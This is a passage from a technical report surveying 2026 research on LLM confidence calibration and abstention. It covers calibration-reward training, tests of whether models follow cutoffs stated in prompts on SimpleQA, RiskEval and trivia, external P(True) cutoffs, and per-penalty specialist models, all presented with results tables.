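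The RLCR confidences that He and colleagues examined were also all multiples of 0.1, although the prompt allowed more decimals. An operator who wants a cutoff stricter than 0.9 can therefore only require a confidence of 1.0.

These experiments are good evidence that a small model can learn to sort its answers to a familiar kind of question by how likely they are to be right, but weaker evidence about a deployed product. The researchers used a program or another model to grade short answers, so the confidence predicts the grade, and exact matching can mark a right answer wrong because of its phrasing. The prompts also asked for confidence in a fixed format, and the test questions came from known collections. An operator's users may ask a mixture of easy and hard questions on which nobody has measured the model's overall accuracy, and how often an answer with a confidence of 0.9 is right depends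 on that accuracy.

### When the training stalls

Other researchers have had less success with calibration rewards. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and found that the calibration error fell but the AUROC did not improve. The model had only shifted among a few high confidence values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy.

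They trace this to the confidence that models state before training. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces. If the model almost never writes "0.3", training can rarely reinforce that value, even when it would have earned a higher reward. Wang, Luo and colleagues prove that the learning signal for each value is proportional to how often the model writes it.

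Their remedy is to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set the target confidence for each response halfway between the question's success rate and that response's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For PGGB, with a success rate of 60%, right answers would get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. They then train on equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the model starts reinforcement learning already using the whole confidence scale. This improved calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

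*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a more complete failure in training Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a reward like RLCR's. Over 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The runs were only lightly tuned, but supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point reduced the calibration error to 0.031.

A model can also get stuck reporting low confidence. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters settled on a confidence of about 10 out of 100 while its written analysis expressed high confidence. It had probably treated the scale as 0 to 10, and the reward reinforced the mistake because low numbers scored better at that stage.

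Calibration training has not always preserved accuracy. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, report that Qwen3-8B reached 74.5% accuracy on science questions after ordinary reinforcement learning but only 65.8% after RLCR. The gap was smaller on questions about using software tools, 65.7% against 61.9%. A model that is better calibrated but nine points less accurate may give fewer right answers at every cutoff.

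Models may have less trouble detecting whether an answer is likely to be correct than expressing that likelihood as a number. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the models' internal activity, but in a direction almost unrelated to the one that governs stated confidence. If this is right, training has to connect the two. Consistent with this, *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) finds that after calibration training, the model gave low confidence to most of its remaining errors, apparently because it made better use of a signal it already had.

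### What later training does to the number

Most of the training developers use to make models better at writing code, following instructions or using tools rewards success and ignores confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that calibration will therefore keep deteriorating until developers measure it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics made models more overconfident.

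Zhang, Peng and colleagues identify self-distillation as a further cause of overconfidence. In this method, a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that is given extra material, such as the solution. The copy's high confidence is justified because it has the solution, but the model learns that confidence along with the reasoning and must then answer without the solution. On tool-use questions, this training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 64.7% to 67.6% and its average confidence from 0.971 to 0.996. The chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 8.5%, because almost all answers now had the same confidence score.

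The researchers corrected this by replacing the copy's confidence with the model's own success rate over several attempts. When they trained the model first on tool use and then on science, the calibration error on science questions was 0.126 with the correction and 0.513 without it. They call the uncorrected result "calibration forgetting", but the model was already poorly calibrated on science questions before any of this training, with an error of 0.587.

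Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model's confidence less reliable. In one setting in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), it worsened the Brier score of stated confidence by 14.7 points, and a gentler method still worsened it by 9.1. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), Xie, Tang and colleagues observed that the later stages of training added little accuracy but substantially increased calibration error. But *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning restored calibrated confidence in a Qwen3 model that had lost it during reinforcement learning, while more reinforcement learning did not.

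Most of these studies start from models that were not trained with a calibration reward, so they are only indirect evidence of how long a trained confidence report would last. Evidence on the largest models is also indirect, because GPT-3 is the only model in the training experiments described here with more than 52 billion parameters. When Zhang, Peng and colleagues asked leading commercial and open models for their confidence on science questions, almost all were overconfident, including the most accurate ones.

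Even a little further training can change how well a confidence score works. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared twelve kinds of score and found that the best one could change from one pass through the training data to the next. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) studied conformal methods, which return a set of possible answers with a guarantee that the set usually includes the right one. After further fine-tuning, this guarantee could fail before accuracy declined. Refitting the threshold on 200 held-out examples for each task typically brought the rate at which sets included the right answer back to within two percentage points of the target. A user who sees only "90% confident" cannot tell that an update has changed what the number means.

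## Tests of whether models follow a cutoff stated in the prompt

A cutoff stated in the prompt controls errors only if the model follows it. A model that follows it answers when its estimated probability of being right is above the cutoff and abstains otherwise. Raising the cutoff may make this model abstain on more questions, but never on fewer. A model that is merely cautious abstains often regardless of the cutoff, so the two can look alike when tested at only one cutoff. Several experiments published in 2026 tested for this difference, mostly with short factual questions, and their results conflict.

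### Frontier models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues call a question an open rubric if the prompt states how the grader will score mistakes and abstentions. In February 2026 they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. With each question they stated a cutoff of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, which correspond to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. For the 0.75 cutoff, they told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and that abstaining would earn 75% credit.

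The models abstained more as the cutoff rose. The table shows their scores at the two higher penalties, as Moon (2026) quotes them in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The "no rule" columns show scores calculated from the published results by applying the same penalties to the answers each model gave when the prompt contained nothing about scoring.

| Model | *L* = 3, no rule | *L* = 3, rule stated | *L* = 9, no rule | *L* = 9, rule stated |
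|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.1 | −0.05 | −1.8 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.8 | −0.31 | −3.5 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.9 | −0.17 | −3.7 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.20 | −2.3 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule reduced every model's losses, and it cut Grok 4's by about two-thirds at a penalty of 9. But every score was still lower than a model would get by always abstaining. The best score in the last column, −1.01, implies that at least 20% of the answers given were wrong, twice the share at which answering scores the same as abstaining under a penalty of 9.

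A model that followed the rule but overestimated its chances of being right would also score below zero, so these losses don't prove that the models ignored the rule. Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence. They also show that the models gave wrong answers that a simple check could catch. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. With the rule for a penalty of 1 in the prompt, this check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55, but used three calls per question.

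GPT-5-mini closely followed a stated cutoff of zero. It abstained on 63.2% of the questions when the prompt gave no rule, but on only 1.5% when the prompt told it never to abstain. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so most of its usual abstentions had been justified. Still, users can get a guess from this model by asking for one, so its default caution is not a fixed cutoff.

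### Changing the penalty without naming a cutoff

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that models barely responded to changes in the penalty for errors. In their test, RiskEval, the prompt gives the points for a right answer, a mistake and an abstention. The model has to work out the cutoff itself, and it is asked to state its confidence along with its answer. They varied the error penalty from 0.1 to 100, which moves the best cutoff from 0.09 to 0.99. The ten models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has very hard expert questions; GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions; and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems.

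The models' abstention rates and stated confidence stayed nearly flat on all three sets. Adding an instruction to abstain when that confidence was too low made almost no difference.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues then calculated how the models would have scored if software had applied the right cutoff to their stated confidence. They divided each score by 1 + *L*, so a model that answers everything scores its accuracy minus the cutoff. The table shows average scores on HLE for penalties of 10 or more.

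| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from the model's own decisions | Score with the cutoff applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.03 |

All ten models gained but still scored below the always-abstain baseline. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, probably because it rarely stated enough confidence for the software to release an answer. On GPQA Diamond, three models rose just above zero at these penalties, with a best score of 0.007. The gains therefore come mostly from withholding wrong answers and provide little evidence that stated confidence can identify answers reliable enough for such high penalties. On the easier GSM8K questions, the external cutoff slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's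 score because the model was usually right but often stated too little confidence.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, separated the effects of different payoffs. They tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. After each abstention they made the model guess, which showed how many right and wrong answers it had withheld. The fourth column of the table gives the cutoff that would maximise the expected score under each set of payoffs.

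| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Best cutoff | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 0.994 | 47% | 9% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.014 | 40% | 6% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | never answer | 78% | 32% |

Multiplying the error penalty by 100 should have made GPT-5 mini abstain on nearly everything, but it had almost no effect. The reward for abstaining had a much larger effect. But when abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, the model still gave about two-thirds of its right answers, although it would have maximised its score by never answering. It abstained more when the prompt made abstaining more attractive, but it did not calculate the cutoff implied by the scores.

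The full I-CALM prompt also asks for a confidence score and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Removing the payoffs raised the share of questions answered to 76% and the error rate among those answers to 43%. Removing the principles raised the two rates to 68% and 42%, while removing the request for a confidence score lowered them to 25% and 26%. Each part of the prompt therefore affects both rates, but an operator cannot predict from the wording what they will be.

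Simply allowing models to abstain has even less predictable effects. When Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%.

They also compared the full prompt with an external cutoff on stated confidence, set to release the same number of answers. GPT-5 mini's error rate among released answers was 35.5% with the prompt and 32.3% with the external cutoff. Llama-3-8B's error rate was lower with the prompt, at 51.5% compared with 57.1%, and Gemini's was about the same with both. A good prompt can thus select answers about as well as a cutoff on stated confidence, but only the external cutoff lets the operator set the coverage directly.

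### Confidence as a cause of abstention

Kumaran and colleagues found evidence that models have usable confidence to compare with a cutoff, which counts against one possible explanation for the flat responses. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice with four options, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. They then added a fifth option for abstaining, without stating a cutoff, and GPT-4o chose it for 56.6% of the questions. GPT-4o's recalibrated token probabilities from the four-option round predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant documents did.

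GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, so it behaved as if it had a default cutoff there. But the transition was gradual. The fitted curve implies it would still answer about 27% of the time at 57% confidence and abstain about 27% of the time at 97%. Of the answers it gave, 69.1% were right, which is lower than the accuracy expected from a sharp cutoff of 77% on a calibrated score.

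To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the difference between its average activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed 500 new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

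According to their analysis, about two-thirds of the effect came from confidence shifting from the abstain option to the real answers, and about a quarter came from changes in how the model acted on a given level of confidence. However, they had sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and in the abstain option, so the added activity may have included a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer.

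In a final experiment, the researchers stated cutoffs from 0 to 100% in the prompt, in steps of ten points, and conclude that models use confidence to apply such instructions. But the cutoffs did not work as written. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a cutoff of 10%. With four options, even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so a model that followed the cutoff would have answered every question.

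The same prompt had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at cutoffs below 80% and on only 34.4% above that. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose one under which Gemma abstained on every question at a cutoff of 100%. The later Gemma results therefore reflect a carefully selected prompt, and an operator's first attempt may do much worse.

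### Naming the abstention reply

Moon's study, published in November 2026, separates the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the stated cutoff. It tested twelve small open models (three training stages from each of four model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters) and eight other models with up to 32 billion. The main set had 500 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from PopQA, and the wording comparisons used half of them. The prompts used the rule of Kalai and colleagues, either alone or with one extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

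With the cutoff at 0.75, this line raised average abstention across the twelve models from 20% to 91%. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter cutoff should raise abstention. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models abstained.

| Model | Rule alone, 0.5 | Rule alone, 0.9 | Line alone | Line and rule, 0.5 | Line and rule, 0.9 |
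|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the twelve | 24 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 59 | 53 | 88 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 41 |

A model that already abstains on 93% of questions can't raise its abstention rate much. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 could have abstained far more often, but their rates rose by only about three percentage points.

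Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than changing the cutoff did. At a cutoff of 0.75, average abstention was 24% when the prompt stated the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% with two paraphrases. It was 55% when the prompt gave no cutoff but permitted the model to say "I don't know". Asking for a reply of a few words reduced abstention to 9%, so the large effect of the "I abstain" line probably comes from naming the reply rather than limiting its length.

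### The same cutoffs applied by software

Moon also tested an external cutoff on the twelve models. Each model answered every question, and Moon used P(True) to measure its confidence in each answer. Isotonic regression then recalibrated these confidence values with labels from the same set of questions, without using any question's label to recalibrate its own value. The last column of the table gives the external cutoff's score minus the score with the "I abstain" line, at the matching error penalty.

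| Cutoff | Coverage with the line | Right, of answers given | Coverage with the external cutoff | Right, of answers given | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% | +0.134 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% | +0.016 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% | +0.063 |

The external cutoff changed coverage in the right direction, as it must, while coverage with the prompt line hardly changed. At 0.5, the external cutoff scored clearly higher in all twelve models. At 0.75 the difference could be due to chance, and at 0.9 both methods scored close to zero. Moon found no clear advantage for P(True) when it selected the same number of answers as the prompted model. The prompted models were therefore choosing their few answers reasonably well, and the external cutoff did better at 0.5 mainly because it let more answers through.

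This result depended on recalibrating with labels from the same source as the test questions. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on the harder PopQA questions, 29% of the answers passed the external cutoff of 0.75, and only about 52% of those were right. The external cutoff scored −0.26, while the "I abstain" line scored 0.02. Recalibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the external cutoff too strict, but it still beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5, with no clear difference at 0.75. Without recalibration, P(True) scored −0.40 at 0.75 on the mixed questions.

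The number of labels mattered less than their source. In a separate test on OLMo 3, recalibrating with 100 labelled trivia questions gave an average score just below zero at the 0.75 cutoff. Using 200 raised the score above zero, and using all 2,540 raised it only a little more.

### Training a model to follow the number

Developers might be able to train models to follow stated cutoffs. Wu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with randomly sampled cutoffs, but it failed until He and colleagues changed how the method scales rewards. Moon tried supervised fine-tuning on 2,276 trivia questions. When the prompt stated a cutoff of 0.5 or 0.9, the training example contained an answer if the recalibrated P(True) was above the cutoff and "I don't know" otherwise. A second version used four cutoffs. The table compares OLMo 3 7B after each version of the training with the original model using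 an external cutoff.

| Stated cutoff | Coverage, trained on 0.5 and 0.9 | Coverage, trained on 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | Coverage, external cutoff | Score, trained on four cutoffs | Score, external cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% | 0.144 | 0.173 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% | 0.065 | 0.112 |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% | 0.048 | 0.079 |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% | −0.001 | 0.036 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001 | −0.016 |

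The model trained on two cutoffs answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at the stricter 0.5, so it had not learned what the cutoff means. Only 3.3% of its training examples at 0.9 contained an answer, and Moon suggests that the model failed to interpolate between 0.5 and a cutoff that was almost always paired with abstaining.

With four cutoffs in training, coverage fell steadily as the stated cutoff rose, including at cutoffs that did not appear in training. This version still failed a test that Moon had set beforehand. The test required its decisions at each new cutoff to match those of the external cutoff at that number better than those at the neighbouring training numbers, and they did not at any of the new cutoffs. A model could fail this test and still follow the stated cutoff, because it may use a different estimate of its chances of being right. The improvement comes from a single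 training run with 50% more examples, so it may be due to the extra training rather than the extra cutoffs.

Both versions were fragile. At a cutoff of 0.75, adding "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question raised coverage from about 1% to more than 92% in the first version, and from about 6% to 93% in the second. An operator who adds a style instruction could switch off the trained abstention without noticing. When the prompt stated an error penalty instead of a cutoff, the first version answered between 32% and 42% of the questions, and it did not answer fewer at a penalty of 4 than at a penalty of 1.

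The same method did better on Qwen2.5-7B. Training on two cutoffs raised its score at the new cutoff of 0.75 from −0.054 to 0.088. Qwen2.5 could answer more of the trivia questions correctly, and 29% of its training examples at the 0.9 cutoff contained an answer, so it had many more examples of answering under a strict cutoff. This result also comes from one training run and a test of 500 questions.

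Moon also fine-tuned both models to state the recalibrated P(True) as a percentage. Two of the three OLMo 3 runs collapsed, giving a confidence of 29% for about 99% of answers. Qwen2.5 learned to use 14 different values, and applying an external cutoff of 0.75 to them scored 0.074. Because the training worked so poorly on OLMo 3, that result is weak evidence about what better training could achieve.

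### Why the results differ

The clearest increase in abstention came from four of the strongest models available in February 2026. Moon gave the same rule to four small models on 200 questions from a checked version of SimpleQA, and none abstained detectably more at a cutoff of 0.9 than at 0.75. Size or capability may therefore matter, but cannot fully explain the results, because RiskEval found flat abstention in recent commercial models too. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 models with penalties in the prompt and found only a partial response. The newest model in the experiments described here, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, dates from March 2026, so the results may not hold for later releases.

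On very easy or very hard questions, a model can follow the stated cutoff and still abstain at about the same rate when the cutoff changes, because few of its answers have a confidence between the cutoffs tested. Most models get nearly every GSM8K question right, so answering almost all of them is the best policy at most penalties for wrong answers. On HLE, a model that is wrongly 95% sure of most of its answers could follow every cutoff up to 0.95 and still abstain at about the same rate at each of them.

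Differences in prompt wording may affect how often models abstain. RiskEval prompts models for their "best answer" without mentioning a cutoff, which may encourage them to answer. Kalai and colleagues state the cutoff explicitly, although their small test with error penalties gave similar results. In Kumaran and colleagues' instructed-cutoff prompts, abstaining means asking an all-knowing model for advice. This is more useful than just saying "I don't know", which may explain why GPT-4o abstained so readily even at a cutoff of 10%.

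**Grading.** In multiple choice, choosing the fifth option is clearly an abstention, but in free text a grader has to decide whether a vague or unfinished reply counts. Moon's main grader, a language model, counted about 20% of replies as abstentions at a cutoff of 0.75, but more than a third of these lacked an explicit abstention in the first sentence. For three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions were of this kind, and a simple rule that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost none. On a random sample of replies, the language model agreed with the final labels from a blind check 97% of the time, and the simple rule 84%. For a reasoning model from the OLMo 3 family, the abstention rate was 20% with one grader and 1% with the other.

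### Checks that separate obedience from caution

A tester can start by changing only the cutoff between prompts and including a prompt that offers abstention without a cutoff. Moon measured 91% abstention when the prompt contained both the cutoff rule and the "I abstain" line, and the line alone accounted for 54 of those percentage points. A tester who used only one cutoff would have attributed all of the abstention to the rule.

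Averages can also hide contradictory decisions on individual questions. If a model declines a question at 0.5, it should not answer the same question at 0.9. OLMo 3 7B broke this rule on 40% of the questions across five cutoffs, and the twelve models averaged 13.5%. Some reversals may be noise. When Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 questions at a fixed cutoff, OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times for only 45 of them. Tests therefore need repeated runs at one cutoff as a baseline. Consistent decisions also don't prove that a model follows the cutoff, since a model that abstains on every question is consistent too.

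Moon tested whether models can compare a stated probability with a cutoff. Each model was shown its own answer and the answer's chance of being correct, then asked whether to release it under each cutoff. An answer with a 70% chance should pass at 0.5 and fail at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means a sharp response to the cutoff and 0 means none, the twelve models averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31, but their abstention on real questions barely changed with the cutoff (see the table above). Some models can apparently compare two numbers in the prompt without applying the same comparison to their own confidence.

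Agreement between a model's decisions and its stated confidence is limited evidence that it follows the cutoff. Moon's Tulu 3 models made the decision their stated confidence called for on about 96% of questions, because they nearly always stated very high confidence and nearly always answered. A model that followed the cutoff but was overconfident would produce the same pattern.

Finally, the tester needs to know what the model would have answered when it abstained. Forcing the model to guess, as in I-CALM, shows whether it withholds mainly wrong answers, and the score at the stated penalty shows whether the answers it gives are worth having. A model can abstain often and still answer badly. On the checked SimpleQA questions, OLMo 3 7B abstained 88% of the time at a cutoff of 0.75, and all 24 answers it gave were wrong.

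## Experiments that compare trained policies with external cutoffs

To compare a trained-in policy with an external cutoff, researchers have to apply both to the same model and score them at the same error penalties. The two most direct comparisons had different results. Terven and colleagues got their best results on trivia by applying an external cutoff to a trained score. Mohamadi and colleagues got better results on mathematics from models that were each trained for one penalty than from a cutoff on stated confidence.

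### A trained selector for trivia answers

In October 2026, Terven and colleagues tested both approaches on Qwen3-14B, at cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.85. For a cutoff *t*, they gave 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A wrong answer therefore lost about 1.9 times as much as a right answer gained at the lower cutoff, and about 5.7 times as much at the higher one. The test questions were 2,000 from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions.

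The simpler external system filtered answers by P(True), recalibrated on 500 labelled trivia questions. The other was a learned selector, a copy of the model with a small set of extra weights. The researchers trained it on 8,000 of the model's own graded answers to predict whether an answer was right, then recalibrated it on the same 500 questions. In the trained-in systems, the model itself learned through reinforcement learning to answer or abstain, with the cutoff stated in the prompt. The table averages the results over both cutoffs.

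| System | TriviaQA coverage | Selective risk | Score | NQ-Open coverage | Selective risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, cutoff in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Filter on P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

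At a cutoff of 0.65, the selector and the filter both answered about 40% of the trivia questions, but the selector's selective risk was 16.2% and the filter's was 23.0%. At 0.85, the filter released only two of its 2,000 answers, while the selector released 21% with a selective risk of 11.3%. Recalibrating P(True) with the selector's 8,000 training labels changed almost nothing, so the extra labels alone do not explain the gain. The selector ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.852 against the filter's 0.779.

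Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from −0.141 to around zero, so it taught the model to abstain. But the differences among the four versions changed direction between training runs and could be due to chance. The trained models barely adjusted to the stated cutoff. On a panel of 200 trivia questions, raising the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.95 lowered coverage from 46% to 1% for the selector, but only from 30% to 25% for the best reinforcement-learning version.

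None of the systems beat the always-abstain baseline on NQ-Open. The selector was trained only on trivia, and at a cutoff of 0.65, 46% of its NQ-Open answers were wrong. An error rate above 35% loses points at that cutoff. Strict grading accounts for part of the poor result. A human review of 150 responses from both datasets found 40 correct answers that exact matching had marked wrong. Correcting these grades raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004 and barely changed its lead on TriviaQA.

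### How the penalty can vanish from the learning signal

Terven and colleagues identify one obstacle to training a cutoff, which is that their method can produce the same learning signal at different values of *t*. The method samples several responses to each question and subtracts from each reward the average reward of the others. Suppose the model gives eight answers to the PGGB question, five right and three wrong. With *t* at 0.5, the reward is 0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. With *t* at 0.9, the rewards are 0.1 and −0.9. Every reward and every average falls by 0.4, so the learning signal remains +0.43 for each right answer and −0.71 for each wrong one.

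The cutoff affects the signal only if at least one of the eight responses is an abstention, because the reward for abstaining stays at zero. The other version of the score, which gives 1 for a right answer and −*L* for a wrong one, multiplies every difference by 1 + *L*. This strengthens the signal but still does not favour abstaining.

Reinforcement learning may not teach a model to abstain if the model never abstained beforehand. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained the 2-billion-parameter model Granite-3.3-2B on open-ended mathematics problems. It abstained on 0.03% of them before reinforcement learning and on none afterwards. When they first fine-tuned the model on examples of abstention, its abstention rate after reinforcement learning ranged from 5% to 98%, depending on the reward.

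Even a model that abstains during training may not settle at the intended cutoff. On multiple-choice medical questions, Jha and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from −0.25 to 0 and then to 0.3, which raises the implied cutoff from 0.375 to 0.5 and then 0.65. The small model's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% and then 100%. Qwen3-4B's rate rose more gradually, from 6.5% to 16% and then 41%. Each test had only about 100 questions, but the small model's jumps are too large to be noise.

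### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues first tested whether training was necessary. They gave 11 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the option of saying "I don't know" and stated penalties for errors from 1 to 100. On 1,273 medical exam questions from MedQA, no model abstained, although error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. Abstention was also rare on school mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, some models did respond to the penalties, and GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100. On one mathematics problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote in its reasoning that "I don't know" was the safest reply because the question was ambiguous, then gave a wrong number.

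Their alternative, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate "specialist" model for each error penalty. The first experiment used logic puzzles in which the solver has to work out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. Without a penalty, Qwen3-1.7B got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. Penalties from 1 to 5 cut the wrong answers to a few percent, and the models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones.

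Higher penalties made training less stable. At a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training before falling back to 10%. At 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

In the second experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. For comparison, they trained the same model with RLCR and applied the cutoff *L*/(1 + *L*) to its stated confidence. The table gives percentages of 2,538 problems, and the last column is the specialist's lead in points per hundred problems.

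| *L* | Cutoff | Specialist: right | Wrong | Abstained | RLCR: right | Wrong | Abstained | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 88.7 | 11.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 87.3 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 80.9 | 5.8 | 13.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 80.9 | 5.8 | 13.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 42.7 | 2.6 | 54.7 | 18.6 |

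The specialists' wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% as the penalty rose, and they scored higher than the RLCR model at every penalty above zero. Part of this lead comes from how the researchers set the cutoff for RLCR. The RLCR model's results are nearly identical at cutoffs of 0.67 and 0.83, but its coverage then drops from 87% to 45% at 0.91. This pattern would occur if many answers had a stated confidence of exactly 0.9, and He and colleagues found that their own RLCR model stated confidence only in multiples of 0.1.

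An operator who tuned the cutoff on labelled problems would do better. At a penalty of 10, a cutoff of 0.83 yields 23 points per hundred problems, compared with 17 for a cutoff of 0.91. At a penalty of 2, a cutoff of 0.5 is better than 0.67. With the best tested cutoffs, the specialist's lead falls from 4.4 points to about 1 at a penalty of 2, and from 18.6 to about 12 at a penalty of 10.

The rest of the specialist's lead at a penalty of 10 reflects a weakness in RLCR's confidence. When RLCR's coverage fell from 87% to 45%, its selective risk fell only from 6.7% to 5.7%, so its confidence did little to separate right from wrong among the most confident answers. The specialist answered 66% of the problems at that penalty, with a selective risk of 4.2%. At a penalty of 5, both systems answered 87% of the problems, and their selective risks were closer, at 6.0% for the specialist and 6.7% for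 RLCR. Mohamadi and colleagues did not compare the specialists with a separately trained selector, which was the best method on trivia.

A strict specialist also withholds many answers that another operator would want. The model trained without a penalty got 75% right on the problems that the penalty-10 specialist usually declined. Abstaining on these problems is correct at a penalty of 10, where answering requires a 91% chance of being right, but not at a penalty of 1.

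The third experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, and also tested the specialists on MedQA, whose questions are much longer.

| *L* | MedMCQA coverage | Accuracy of answers | MedQA coverage | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 59.3% | 75.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 75.5% | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 87.0% | 5.6% | 85.7% |

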